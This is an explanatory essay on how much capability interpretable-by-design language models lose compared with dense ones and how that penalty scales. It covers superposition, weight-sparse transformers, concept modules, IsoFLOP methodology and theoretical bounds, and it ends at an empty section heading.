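# The performance cost of interpretable-by-design neural networks, and how it scales

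## Networks trained to be readable, and the question of their cost

An interpretable-by-design neural network is one whose developers constrain its architecture or training so that people can understand its internal parts. Most neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, have no such constraint. Their developers choose how the network learns but not what it learns, and nobody can directly read what it has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

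Researchers can study ordinary networks after training, or train simpler ones instead. The simpler networks usually predict text less accurately than ordinary networks trained on the same budget, or need a bigger budget to match them. This shortfall is the interpretability penalty, which many writers call a tax. Published estimates range from a thousandfold increase in computing to a small gain in performance, and the networks behind them were trained under very different constraints.

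### What a language model is made of

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly all the weights are nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that a single neuron in such a network has thousands of connections.

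Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts in order. An embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which contains the neurons and treats each position separately. An unembedding turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

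Each layer of a transformer takes its input from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to that total. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues expected this to make the stream unusually hard to interpret.

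### Loss and compute

The standard score for a language model is its loss, the average error of its next-token predictions. For each token in a test text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and compute −ln *p*. The average of these values over N tokens is the loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens)

Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model's loss on a token is 0.69 nats if it gives the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if it gives it one in a hundred. An average loss of 2 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the right token is e⁻², or about 13.5%. If a constraint raises the loss by 0.1 nats, that typical probability falls by roughly a tenth. Whether that is a large drop depends on how much extra training it would take to reverse it.

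The compute used to train a network is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A common approximation, which Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses, is C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute, P is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process a token and about four more to work out how the weight should change. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The same compute could train a model with half the parameters on twice the tokens, so a fair comparison between a readable network and a dense one fixes the compute and lets the size vary.

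### Superposition, or why neurons are hard to read

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. On the usual account, a network stores each feature as a direction in its activation space. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so if a network stores three features in two dimensions, some of them must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small trained networks.

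Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with colours. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store red, green and blue. It can space the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each colour is read back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's direction, then applying ReLU. Pure red is stored as (1, 0). Its dot products are 1 with red and −1/2 with each of the others, and ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so red is recovered exactly. Red and green together are stored as (1/2, √3/2), which reads back as red and green at half strength and no blue. This distortion is called interference. When all three colours are at full strength, their vectors cancel to (0, 0) and nothing is recovered. Some different mixtures are also stored as the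 same vector. Dark red (one third red, nothing else) and salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) are both stored as (1/3, 0). If at most two of the three colours ever appear together, though, each point represents only one mixture.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Features of language are mostly sparse. For instance, very few tokens refer to any particular person. In a toy experiment by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

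Individual neurons are hard for a person to interpret. In the colour example, the first neuron takes the value 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue, so someone who sees −1/2 cannot tell which of the two it means. The second neuron goes up for green and down for blue. Neither neuron stands for a single colour, so nobody could write a dictionary giving each neuron one meaning. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

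Real models seem to rely heavily on superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. They found strong superposition in four families of open models. They also found that among models of equal width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss, which is a first reason to suspect that constraining a model against superposition will worsen its performance.

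Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features at right angles also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes. A network with room for every feature could therefore still have unreadable neurons.

### Explaining a finished network, or training a readable one

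Post-hoc interpretability methods explain an ordinary network after training. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which is intended to undo superposition. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. For developers, a large advantage of these methods is that they leave the model as capable as it was.

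Explanations produced after training have a weakness, which is that they are separate from the model they explain. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, and a dictionary entry can help to reconstruct an activation without having any causal effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes both points in arguing for a different approach. The scores used to judge such explanations can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

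Interpretability by design tries to make the explanation part of the computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives linear models and decision trees as the classic cases, because people can see how they reach a prediction by inspecting them. Neither is powerful enough for open-ended language. For language models, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* the test that the readable components must lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one directly changes what the model produces.

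*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations* puts mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal algorithms, in a third category because it looks for structure that is really in the network, not just an explanation that fits its behaviour. That distinction is reasonable for explanations but matters less for performance. Reverse-engineering a finished dense network takes researchers' time and some computing but doesn't affect the network's capability, whereas a constraint during training changes the resulting network. Researchers can use both approaches, and OpenAI presents its readable networks as a complement to post-hoc work on dense ones.

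### Three families of constraint

**Sparse weights.** The most direct way to make a network readable is to remove connections. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they keep the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Sparsity here means having few connections, not having features that rarely occur, as in the colour example. With so few connections per neuron, a person can trace which neurons feed which, and the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually,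 far more than in dense models, where a single weight can take part in many unrelated computations.

**Concept modules.** Here the builders leave the body of the transformer alone and insert a layer just before the output. It replaces the model's internal state with a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, combines concepts that people have labelled, such as "legal" or "apology". The second, û, combines concepts that the model discovers during training, and the remainder term ε holds whatever the other two leave out. (Guide Labs calls ε the "residual", but it is unrelated to the residual stream.) Because the output layer is linear, the logit of each possible next token splits exactly into contributions from the individual concepts and the remainder. An older and stricter design, the concept bottleneck, passes everything through the labelled concepts, which discards any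 information they don't cover. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, added the discovered concepts to a language model so that it could learn things nobody had labelled.

Another varied group of designs changes the network's neurons, layers or experts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and sets the rest to zero, which produces neurons that mostly respond to one thing. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream in two, so that attention layers update one half and MLP layers the other, and a reader can tell which kind of layer contributed what. Other designs start from mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, and try to give each subnetwork a recognisable speciality. Ordinary mixture-of-experts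 models are not weight-sparse, because nearly all their weights are nonzero, even though only some are used at a time.

The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues divides the field differently, into five categories that overlap a good deal. They also note that researchers have tested most of these architectures only at small or moderate scale. This limits most of the evidence on cost.

### How much, at what scale, and at whose expense

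How much capability does a readable network lose to a given constraint, compared with a dense network given the same compute? Does that loss grow, shrink or hold steady as models get larger? Would a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, accept the loss without a legal obligation or proof that the constraint improves safety?

The value of small experiments depends on how the extra compute a readable network needs changes with scale. If a readable network needs twice the compute of a dense one at every size, it will need twice the compute at the frontier, which is expensive but conceivable. If the multiplier instead doubles every time compute grows tenfold, it rises from 2 to 16 after three tenfold increases, and a promising result in a small model is little evidence about a large one. The developer's decision also depends on how the multiplier scales,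 because the developer would be paying for a frontier model.

Two groups have published very different outlooks for interpretable models at scale. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, whose sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense ones, write that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company built around interpretable models, report that interpretability improves with scale and that their concept module adds only "a small, fixed scaling offset". In a summary of the same work, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs adds that a growing penalty would make interpretability impractical at frontier scale, where it matters most.

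These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different amounts of readability. Weight sparsity simplifies the computation from embedding to output. A concept module makes one layer near the end readable, on top of a transformer body as dense as any other, and Guide Labs itself describes the result as "not a fully transparent model". Part of the difference in reported overhead therefore reflects how much of the network each method makes readable. Incentives also differ, since Guide Labs has a product to promote, while OpenAI's researchers were describing the limits of their own method and had little reason to exaggerate them. But their pessimism is about weight sparsity, not every constraint. OpenAI names more efficient ways of training for interpretability as one path forward, and suggests that these might be easier to put into production.

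## How the penalty is measured

The size of an interpretability penalty depends on what researchers hold equal when they compare a readable network with a dense one. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), a review of the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, breaks any claim that one method is faster than another into a ratio:

speedup = (resource the baseline needs to reach a target) / (resource the new method needs to reach it)

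The resource may be tokens, training steps, FLOPs or seconds, and the target may be a final loss, an intermediate loss or a test score. A penalty is the inverse of the same ratio, so it depends on the same choices.

### What "equal" can mean

Researchers can match two models on total parameters, nonzero parameters, training FLOPs, hardware time or inference compute. The same interpretable model can show no penalty or a large one, depending on which of these is matched.

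Total parameter count is the easiest quantity to match. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are single neurons, small enough for a person to decode one at a time. It has 84.7 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 33.93. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) A dense model with exactly as many parameters reached 29.36, a loss about 0.14 nats lower. But the dense model did about 93 times as much arithmetic per token in its MLP layers, because it used all its neurons on every token. With those layers narrowed to match the mixture-of-experts model's arithmetic per token, the dense model reached 34.49, slightly worse than the mixture-of-experts model.

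The readable model is clearly worse at equal parameters and slightly better at equal arithmetic. The advantage at equal arithmetic is uncertain because 33.93 was the best of three runs, and the other two were about 34.4. Ternovtsii and Bilak also concede that nobody would deploy a dense model with MLP layers that narrow.

Counting nonzero parameters understates the hardware time a weight-sparse network needs. Suppose a weight matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Only 100,000 multiplications per token affect the result, but ordinary GPU code carries out all 100 million. Code that skips the zeros generally can't use the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues put an H100 chip's throughput at about 989 trillion operations per second on tensor cores and about 60 trillion on everything else. Skipping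 the zeros would cut the arithmetic by a factor of 1,000, but the remaining operations would run about 16 times slower, even before counting the time to fetch scattered weights from memory. A small dense layer with the same number of nonzero weights takes far less hardware time.

Training FLOPs are a better default, but they need careful accounting. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several small language models that share a backbone and train for the same 5,000 steps. The ordinary model has 4.21 million parameters, and the concept-based ones have between 4.92 and 9.78 million, so equal steps probably don't mean equal compute. *N-vium* (2026), about a transformer with several exits at different depths, shows how to correct for this. N-vium needs more training FLOPs per token than a dense model of the same size, so its developers train the dense baseline on proportionally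 more tokens:

D(dense) = D(N-vium) × FLOPs per token(N-vium) / FLOPs per token(dense)

They also compare it with a dense model that generates text at the same speed, which is a match on hardware time.

Even the FLOP count depends on which operations are included. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) presents NESTOR, a mixture-of-experts design that routes tokens among several attention modules as well as among experts. NESTOR uses no more compute than its baselines when the count includes the arithmetic of attention, but 4 to 8% more under the common shortcut of counting only the linear layers. That difference matters because NESTOR's reported advantage over an ordinary mixture-of-experts model is 13 to 29%, though it would be trivial beside a thousandfold penalty.

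Running cost is a further measure, since a developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla performed better, and because it has 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, it needs roughly a quarter of the arithmetic per token. Two models that cost the same to train can therefore differ fourfold in running cost.

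### The IsoFLOP method

An interpretability constraint can change which model size performs best for a given compute budget. Comparing an interpretable and a dense network at a single size may therefore test one at its best size and the other far from it. The IsoFLOP method, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, avoids this by finding the best size for each design separately.

1. Fix a compute budget C, for example 10¹⁹ FLOPs.
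2. Train models of several sizes, giving each one the number of tokens that uses up the budget, D = C/(6P). A model with 100 million parameters gets about 17 billion tokens, and one with a billion parameters gets 1.7 billion.
3. Plot the final loss against the logarithm of model size. The points form a valley, because the smallest models have too little capacity and the largest see too little text.
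4. Fit a parabola, L = a(log P − log P\*)² + L\*, and read off its minimum. P\* is the best size for that budget and L\* is the best loss.
5. Repeat at other budgets. The minima trace a curve of best loss against compute.
6. Do all of this for the other design, and compare the two curves.

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and models of up to 16 billion parameters. The best model size grew roughly as the square root of compute. Madsen and colleagues apply the method to interpretable models, with four budgets and four to six model sizes per budget. For mixture-of-experts models, P has to be the number of active parameters, the ones used for a given token, because the formula would otherwise count arithmetic the model never does. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) runs its comparison this way.

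The valley is not exactly a parabola. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fitted minimum is therefore slightly off the true one whenever loss improves at different rates with size and with data, even if the measurements contain no noise. The error grows with the range of sizes. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published figures, it is 0.3% when the sizes run from half to twice the optimum, and 4.1% when they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times. It also grows when the range is not centred on the optimum. Using the published data for Meta's Llama 3, Czech and colleagues estimate that the method would waste 6.5% of the final training budget by choosing the wrong size. Errors of this order hardly affect a finding that a readable network needs twice the compute, but they could hide a difference of 5%. Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the whole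 loss formula at once, which largely removes the bias.

### From a loss gap to a compute multiplier

The IsoFLOP method yields two curves, and the vertical distance between them is the loss gap. The horizontal distance is more useful for setting a budget, because it is the extra compute the readable network needs to match the dense one. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) define the compute multiplier as the ratio of the compute the two designs need to reach the same loss, according to their fitted curves. *SNOO* (2025), which presents a method for training language models, also reports its gains as compute factors, on the grounds that the value of a 1% improvement changes at large scale.

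The simplest conversion treats loss as a power law, L = kC^(−a). Suppose a readable network's loss is higher than the dense model's by a fraction δ at every budget. To match the loss that the dense model reaches with compute C, it needs m times as much, where

(1 + δ) · k(mC)^(−a) = kC^(−a)

Solving for m gives

m = (1 + δ)^(1/a)

Madsen and colleagues measured a = 0.06 for their ordinary next-token models. With that exponent, a 5% higher loss corresponds to a compute difference of about 2.3 times (1.05^16.7), and a 10% higher loss to about 4.9 times. The multipliers are large because loss falls so slowly with compute that halving it would take about 100,000 times as much.

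This conversion leaves something out. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring its loss down to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore write the loss as

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the costs of having a finite model and finite data. When the model size is optimal for the budget, both of those terms shrink at the same rate, as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which Czech and colleagues use, the exponent comes to 0.15. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gets a close fit to another set of training runs with an exponent of 1/6, or 0.17. So the loss is better written as L = E + r(C), where r is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove, and falls roughly as C^(−0.15).

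Now give the readable network a loss exactly *g* nats higher than the dense model's at every budget. To match the dense model, it must bring its own reducible loss down from r to r − g:

m = (r / (r − g))^(1/0.15)

For a gap of 0.05 nats, the multiplier is (1/0.95)^(6.7), or about 1.4, when r is 1.0, and (0.25/0.20)^(6.7), or about 4.4, when r is 0.25. Reducing r from 1.0 to 0.25 takes 4^(6.7), or roughly 10,000, times more compute. A fixed loss gap therefore means a larger compute penalty as r falls. If r ever fell to 0.05, the multiplier would become infinite, and no amount of compute would let the readable network catch up.

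The exponents of 0.06 and 0.15 are compatible. If the floor E is 1.69, Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, and the loss above it, r, is 1.0, the total loss falls as if its exponent were about 0.056, because most of it can't fall. By r = 0.25, the apparent exponent has dropped to about 0.02. The simple conversion is therefore a fair guide only near the scale where the exponent was measured. With the floor included, making up for a 5% higher loss takes about 2.6 times the compute when r is 1.0 and about 26 times when r is 0.25.

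### Four ways a penalty can change with scale

The readable network's curve can differ from the dense network's in four basic ways. The table gives an example of each, from the point where the dense network's reducible loss is 1.0 to the point where it is 0.25, which takes about 10,000 times as much compute.

| Case | Example | Loss gap in nats, start → end | Compute multiplier, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
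| Constant multiplier | Always needs twice the compute | 0.11 → 0.03 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Constant gap | Loss always 0.05 nats higher | 0.05 → 0.05 | 1.4 → 4.4 |
| Different exponent | Reducible loss falls as C^(−0.13) instead of C^(−0.15), from an equal start | 0 → 0.05 | 1.0 → 4.1 |
| Different irreducible loss | Floor 0.02 nats higher, reducible loss 5% larger | 0.07 → 0.03 | 1.6 → 2.4 |

A shrinking gap is weak evidence of a shrinking penalty, because the gap shrinks as the dense model nears its floor even when the multiplier is constant. In the last row, the gap halves while the multiplier rises by half. A constant gap is the simplest kind of higher floor, but it has its own row because a stable difference in loss is easily mistaken for a stable penalty. Similarly, a term like "fixed offset", which Madsen and colleagues use for their concept module, describes a stable penalty only if the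 multiplier is what stays fixed.

Studies of ordinary architectures have found both constant and changing compute multipliers. NESTOR is close to the constant case. At four sizes, from 100 million to a billion active parameters, Chu and colleagues estimate that an ordinary mixture-of-experts model needs 1.13 to 1.29 times NESTOR's compute, and the two fitted exponents agree to three digits. (Their fit also gives NESTOR a lower loss floor, so its advantage would eventually grow if the fit held.) In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a difference in exponent between transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times to reach 2.5. Most of the other changes they tested, such as newer activation functions and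 ways of encoding position, gave roughly the same gain at every scale.

Chen and colleagues found that changes of architecture can affect the exponent as well as the constants, although researchers have often assumed that they affect only the constants. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, an ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times the compute to match one that had layers added partway through training. The ratio rose to 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵. These designs show that both patterns occur, but none of them tests interpretability.

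Distinguishing the cases requires measurements over a wide range of compute, and floors are especially hard to estimate. Madsen and colleagues put their dense model's irreducible loss at 1.86 nats, with a 90% interval from 1.52 to 1.93, which is about eight times as wide as the 0.05-nat gap in the example. When they used small runs to predict the loss of their 8-billion-parameter model, the formula with a floor missed by 0.11 nats and a plain power law missed by 0.47. Some of this error would cancel in a comparison of two designs on the same data, but a forecast of a small penalty at frontier scale still depends mostly on a guess about the shape of the curve.

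### Where comparisons go wrong

A poorly tuned baseline can make almost any new design look good. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 training algorithms and found that most of the claimed speedups over AdamW, the usual choice, disappeared once every algorithm was tuned fairly. The best remaining speedup fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Similarly, an interpretability penalty can look too small if a team tunes its readable network for months but uses off-the-shelf settings for the dense model. The penalty can also look too large if the readable network is trained with settings chosen for a dense model. Gao and colleagues found, for example, that sparser networks need higher learning rates (bigger adjustments to the weights at each step). Chen and colleagues deal with this by fitting a separate training recipe for every architecture.

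A fixed-size add-on causes a different distortion. The concept module in Madsen and colleagues' experiments makes up about 89% of the parameters in their 10-million-parameter setup but about 4% in their 8-billion-parameter model. This makes their smallest interpretable networks do worse than they otherwise would, so the loss seems to improve faster with compute than it probably will at larger scales. Extrapolating from that steep early improvement will therefore underestimate the penalty for large models.

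Loss can also miss changes that users would notice. While Madsen and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model, its loss levelled off, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. They blame a training schedule that hid too much of the input text, not the concept module, but a comparison based on loss alone would still have missed the decline. An average can also conceal which abilities suffer. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times. These matched a dense transformer of equal effective depth on reasoning tasks but did much worse on memorisation. Small models often score near chance on benchmarks, however, so benchmarks can't show a penalty until the models are fairly large. It is therefore sensible to use loss to fit the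 curve and benchmarks to check that the loss still tracks what people want from the model.

The most serious omission is reporting a penalty without saying how much more readable the design made the model. Any design can bring its penalty close to zero by constraining the model very little. Madsen and colleagues kept a remainder term in their concept module because removing it, so that every prediction went entirely through concepts, reduced capability too much. The penalty they report is therefore for a model with an uninterpreted pathway.

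Gao and colleagues plot each network's loss against the size of its circuits, where a circuit is the smallest part of the network that can still perform a given task. At equal loss, their sparse networks have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense networks. Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the loss worse, so the penalty for weight sparsity depends on how many weights are removed. These results can't be compared directly with those of Madsen and colleagues, who measure the share of a prediction that runs through concepts, because that share and circuit size have no common unit.

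The compute multiplier also rests on the assumption that a network stays equally readable as its developer uses more compute to make up the lost capability. Gao and colleagues found that this depends on how the compute is used. Widening a sparse network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its loss and its circuits. Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a developer who closed the gap that way would lose some readability.

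## Why readable structure may cost capability, and why it need not

Requiring a network to be readable rules out some networks that training could otherwise reach. For a given architecture and size, the readable networks are a subset of all possible networks, so the lowest loss among them cannot be below the lowest loss overall. The two could be equal, however, and training rarely finds either. This comparison also holds size fixed, whereas a developer who holds compute fixed can make the readable network larger if each of its neurons takes less compute to run.

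*Interpretability isn't Free*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues informally that interpretability reduces performance. Training on a huge budget pushes a network to make full use of every neuron. If the trained network holds more concepts than neurons, the extra concepts are presumably lowering the loss, and limiting each neuron to one concept would discard some of them. The post therefore predicts worse performance whenever size and architecture stay fixed, and suggests that untangling the concepts without losing performance would take a larger network, "potentially exponentially" larger. Adding neurons would not solve the problem, because the number of useful concepts has no natural limit. The post acknowledges that this is an intuitive picture that nobody has formalised, but theoretical work on superposition quantifies much of it.

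### How many neurons superposition saves

Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing with them. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so *n* neurons can store exponentially many features, as long as few are active at once. But a network also has to combine features, for example to detect that a text is both in French and about law. Theorists usually study the simplest such combination, the logical AND of two yes-or-no features.

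A single neuron can compute an AND exactly, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The readable solution gives each AND its own neuron. For every pair among *m* features that takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for a thousand features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct a layer whose size grows much more slowly:

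1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and give it a bias of −1. It now fires whenever at least two features in its subset are active.
2. To read off the AND of two particular features, average the neurons whose subsets contain both.
3. Other active features in those subsets cause errors, but so few features are active that the average stays close to the right answer.

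The theorem assumes yes-or-no features, a fixed limit on how many are active at once, and a tolerated error ε in each output. Under these assumptions, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log *m* if every input has its own dimension, and roughly as √m if the inputs are also in superposition. A deep network that performs many such steps also needs layers to correct the errors, and its width grows roughly as m^(2/3).

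These results describe growth for very large *m* and leave out some large factors. With separate inputs, the proof uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸/ε². For a thousand features, (ln m)⁸ is already about 5 million, ten times the size of the readable solution. So the proven saving appears only with many more features, although a tighter construction might need fewer.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how much superposition can save. Their network has to compute a list of m′ ANDs. The proof counts possible lists. If one architecture can handle any list, only its parameters can distinguish one list from another, so there must be at least as many parameter settings as lists. That takes about m′ log m′ bits. In a network whose layers are square, *n* neurons wide, with a fixed number of bits per weight, it follows that

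n ≥ c · √(m′ log m′)

for some constant *c*. A similar bound holds if the network gets a fraction of its inputs wrong. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that gets every answer right with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, close to the limit. The construction assumes that very few inputs are active at once, and its size grows exponentially with that number.

The table compares these figures with those for a network that has one neuron per AND. It uses 1 for the unknown constants and base-2 logarithms, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

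| ANDs computed | Neurons, one per AND | Neurons in the construction | Lower limit on neurons | Cost of avoiding superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,300 | 360 | 8 to 27 times |
| 1 million | 1 million | 20,000 | 4,500 | 50 to 220 times |
| 100 million | 100 million | 270,000 | 52,000 | 380 to 1,900 times |

The multiple rises roughly with the square root of the number of features, which is a reason to expect a bigger penalty in bigger models. Adler and Shavit mention that Anthropic researchers found about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. But a network of *n* neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, so giving each feature its own neuron takes at most roughly n² neurons. The forum post's guess of exponential growth is therefore too pessimistic for problems of this kind.

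The number of neurons is also a poor measure of compute. The limit on parameters applies with or without superposition, so both kinds of network must store about the same amount of information. To compute a million ANDs over a million inputs, the readable network uses two nonzero weights per neuron, 2 million in total, and stores most of its information in the positions of those weights. The superposed network uses full matrices of about 20,000 by 20,000, with 400 million weights each. The readable network would need 200 times fewer multiplications than one of those matrices if the chip could skip zeros with no overhead, but 2,500 times more if the chip had to multiply the full million-by-million matrix.

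Real chips fall between these extremes, and real features probably depend on more than two others. Still, I read the theory as predicting a large penalty in neurons and dense arithmetic, but not necessarily in useful arithmetic. The theory also leaves out training, which has to find the right sparse connections among a trillion possible ones.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work out exact constants for the narrower question of how wide the stored vector must be for one layer to read off every pairwise AND. They assume random feature directions and a fixed number of active features. For a million features with 100 active, their formulas give about 21,000 to 29,000 dimensions, depending on how strictly one counts errors and how one sets the neurons' thresholds. With 10 active, the range is roughly 1,400 to 2,600. Giving each feature its own dimension would take a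 million dimensions. Each AND still has its own readout neuron, so the saving is only in the width of the vector, and it shrinks as more features become active together.

Researchers have not settled how far trained networks compute like this. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques, which routes both inputs of an AND to a shared group of neurons, in small networks trained in the usual way. *Compressed Computation* (2025) takes their results to mean that models face strong pressure to compress computation into few neurons. But Bhagat and colleagues argued in 2025 that the "compressed computation" seen in toy networks is probably not computation in superposition, while *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for networks trained with a different loss. Hänni and colleagues also consider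 it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. If many are not, superposition saves fewer neurons than the theorems suggest, so forbidding it sacrifices less capability.

### How loss falls with width

Neuron counts don't translate directly into loss. Liu and colleagues studied the link in a toy model trained to compress many features into *m* dimensions and reconstruct them, with squared error as the loss. The frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α. They could make superposition weak or strong on the same data by changing the training algorithm to shrink or lengthen the features' vectors.

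With weak superposition, the network stores roughly the *m* most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of everything it ignores. For α above 1 and far more features than dimensions, that gives

L ∝ m^(−(α−1))

With strong superposition, the network stores all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. When many vectors share *m* dimensions, their squared overlaps are about 1/m at best, so L ∝ 1/m over a wide range of α. (The loss falls faster still if α is above about 1.5, a pattern that Liu and colleagues observed but did not prove.)

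If α is 1.2, doubling the width halves the loss under strong superposition but lowers it by only 13% under weak superposition, where halving the loss takes 32 times the width. A network with weak superposition would have to become 100,000 times wider to match the improvement that one with strong superposition gets from a tenfold increase. If readable networks scaled like those with weak superposition, their performance penalty would grow steeply with size.

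Existing language models fit the strong superposition case fairly well. Liu and colleagues fitted L = C/m^a + L₀, where L is loss and m is model width, to the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found an exponent *a* of 0.91 ± 0.04, and inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so under weak superposition, loss would hardly improve with width.

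Liu and colleagues' work is decent evidence that superposition helps ordinary models, but a poor basis for estimating how much capability a readable model would lose. They did not train a language model with superposition suppressed. Their toy model has no transformer layers, and they treat tokens as the features, although language models also represent many other things. They also expect the layers' processing to contribute a similar share of the loss, and to matter more beyond 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly added depth.

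### Many good models, some of them readable

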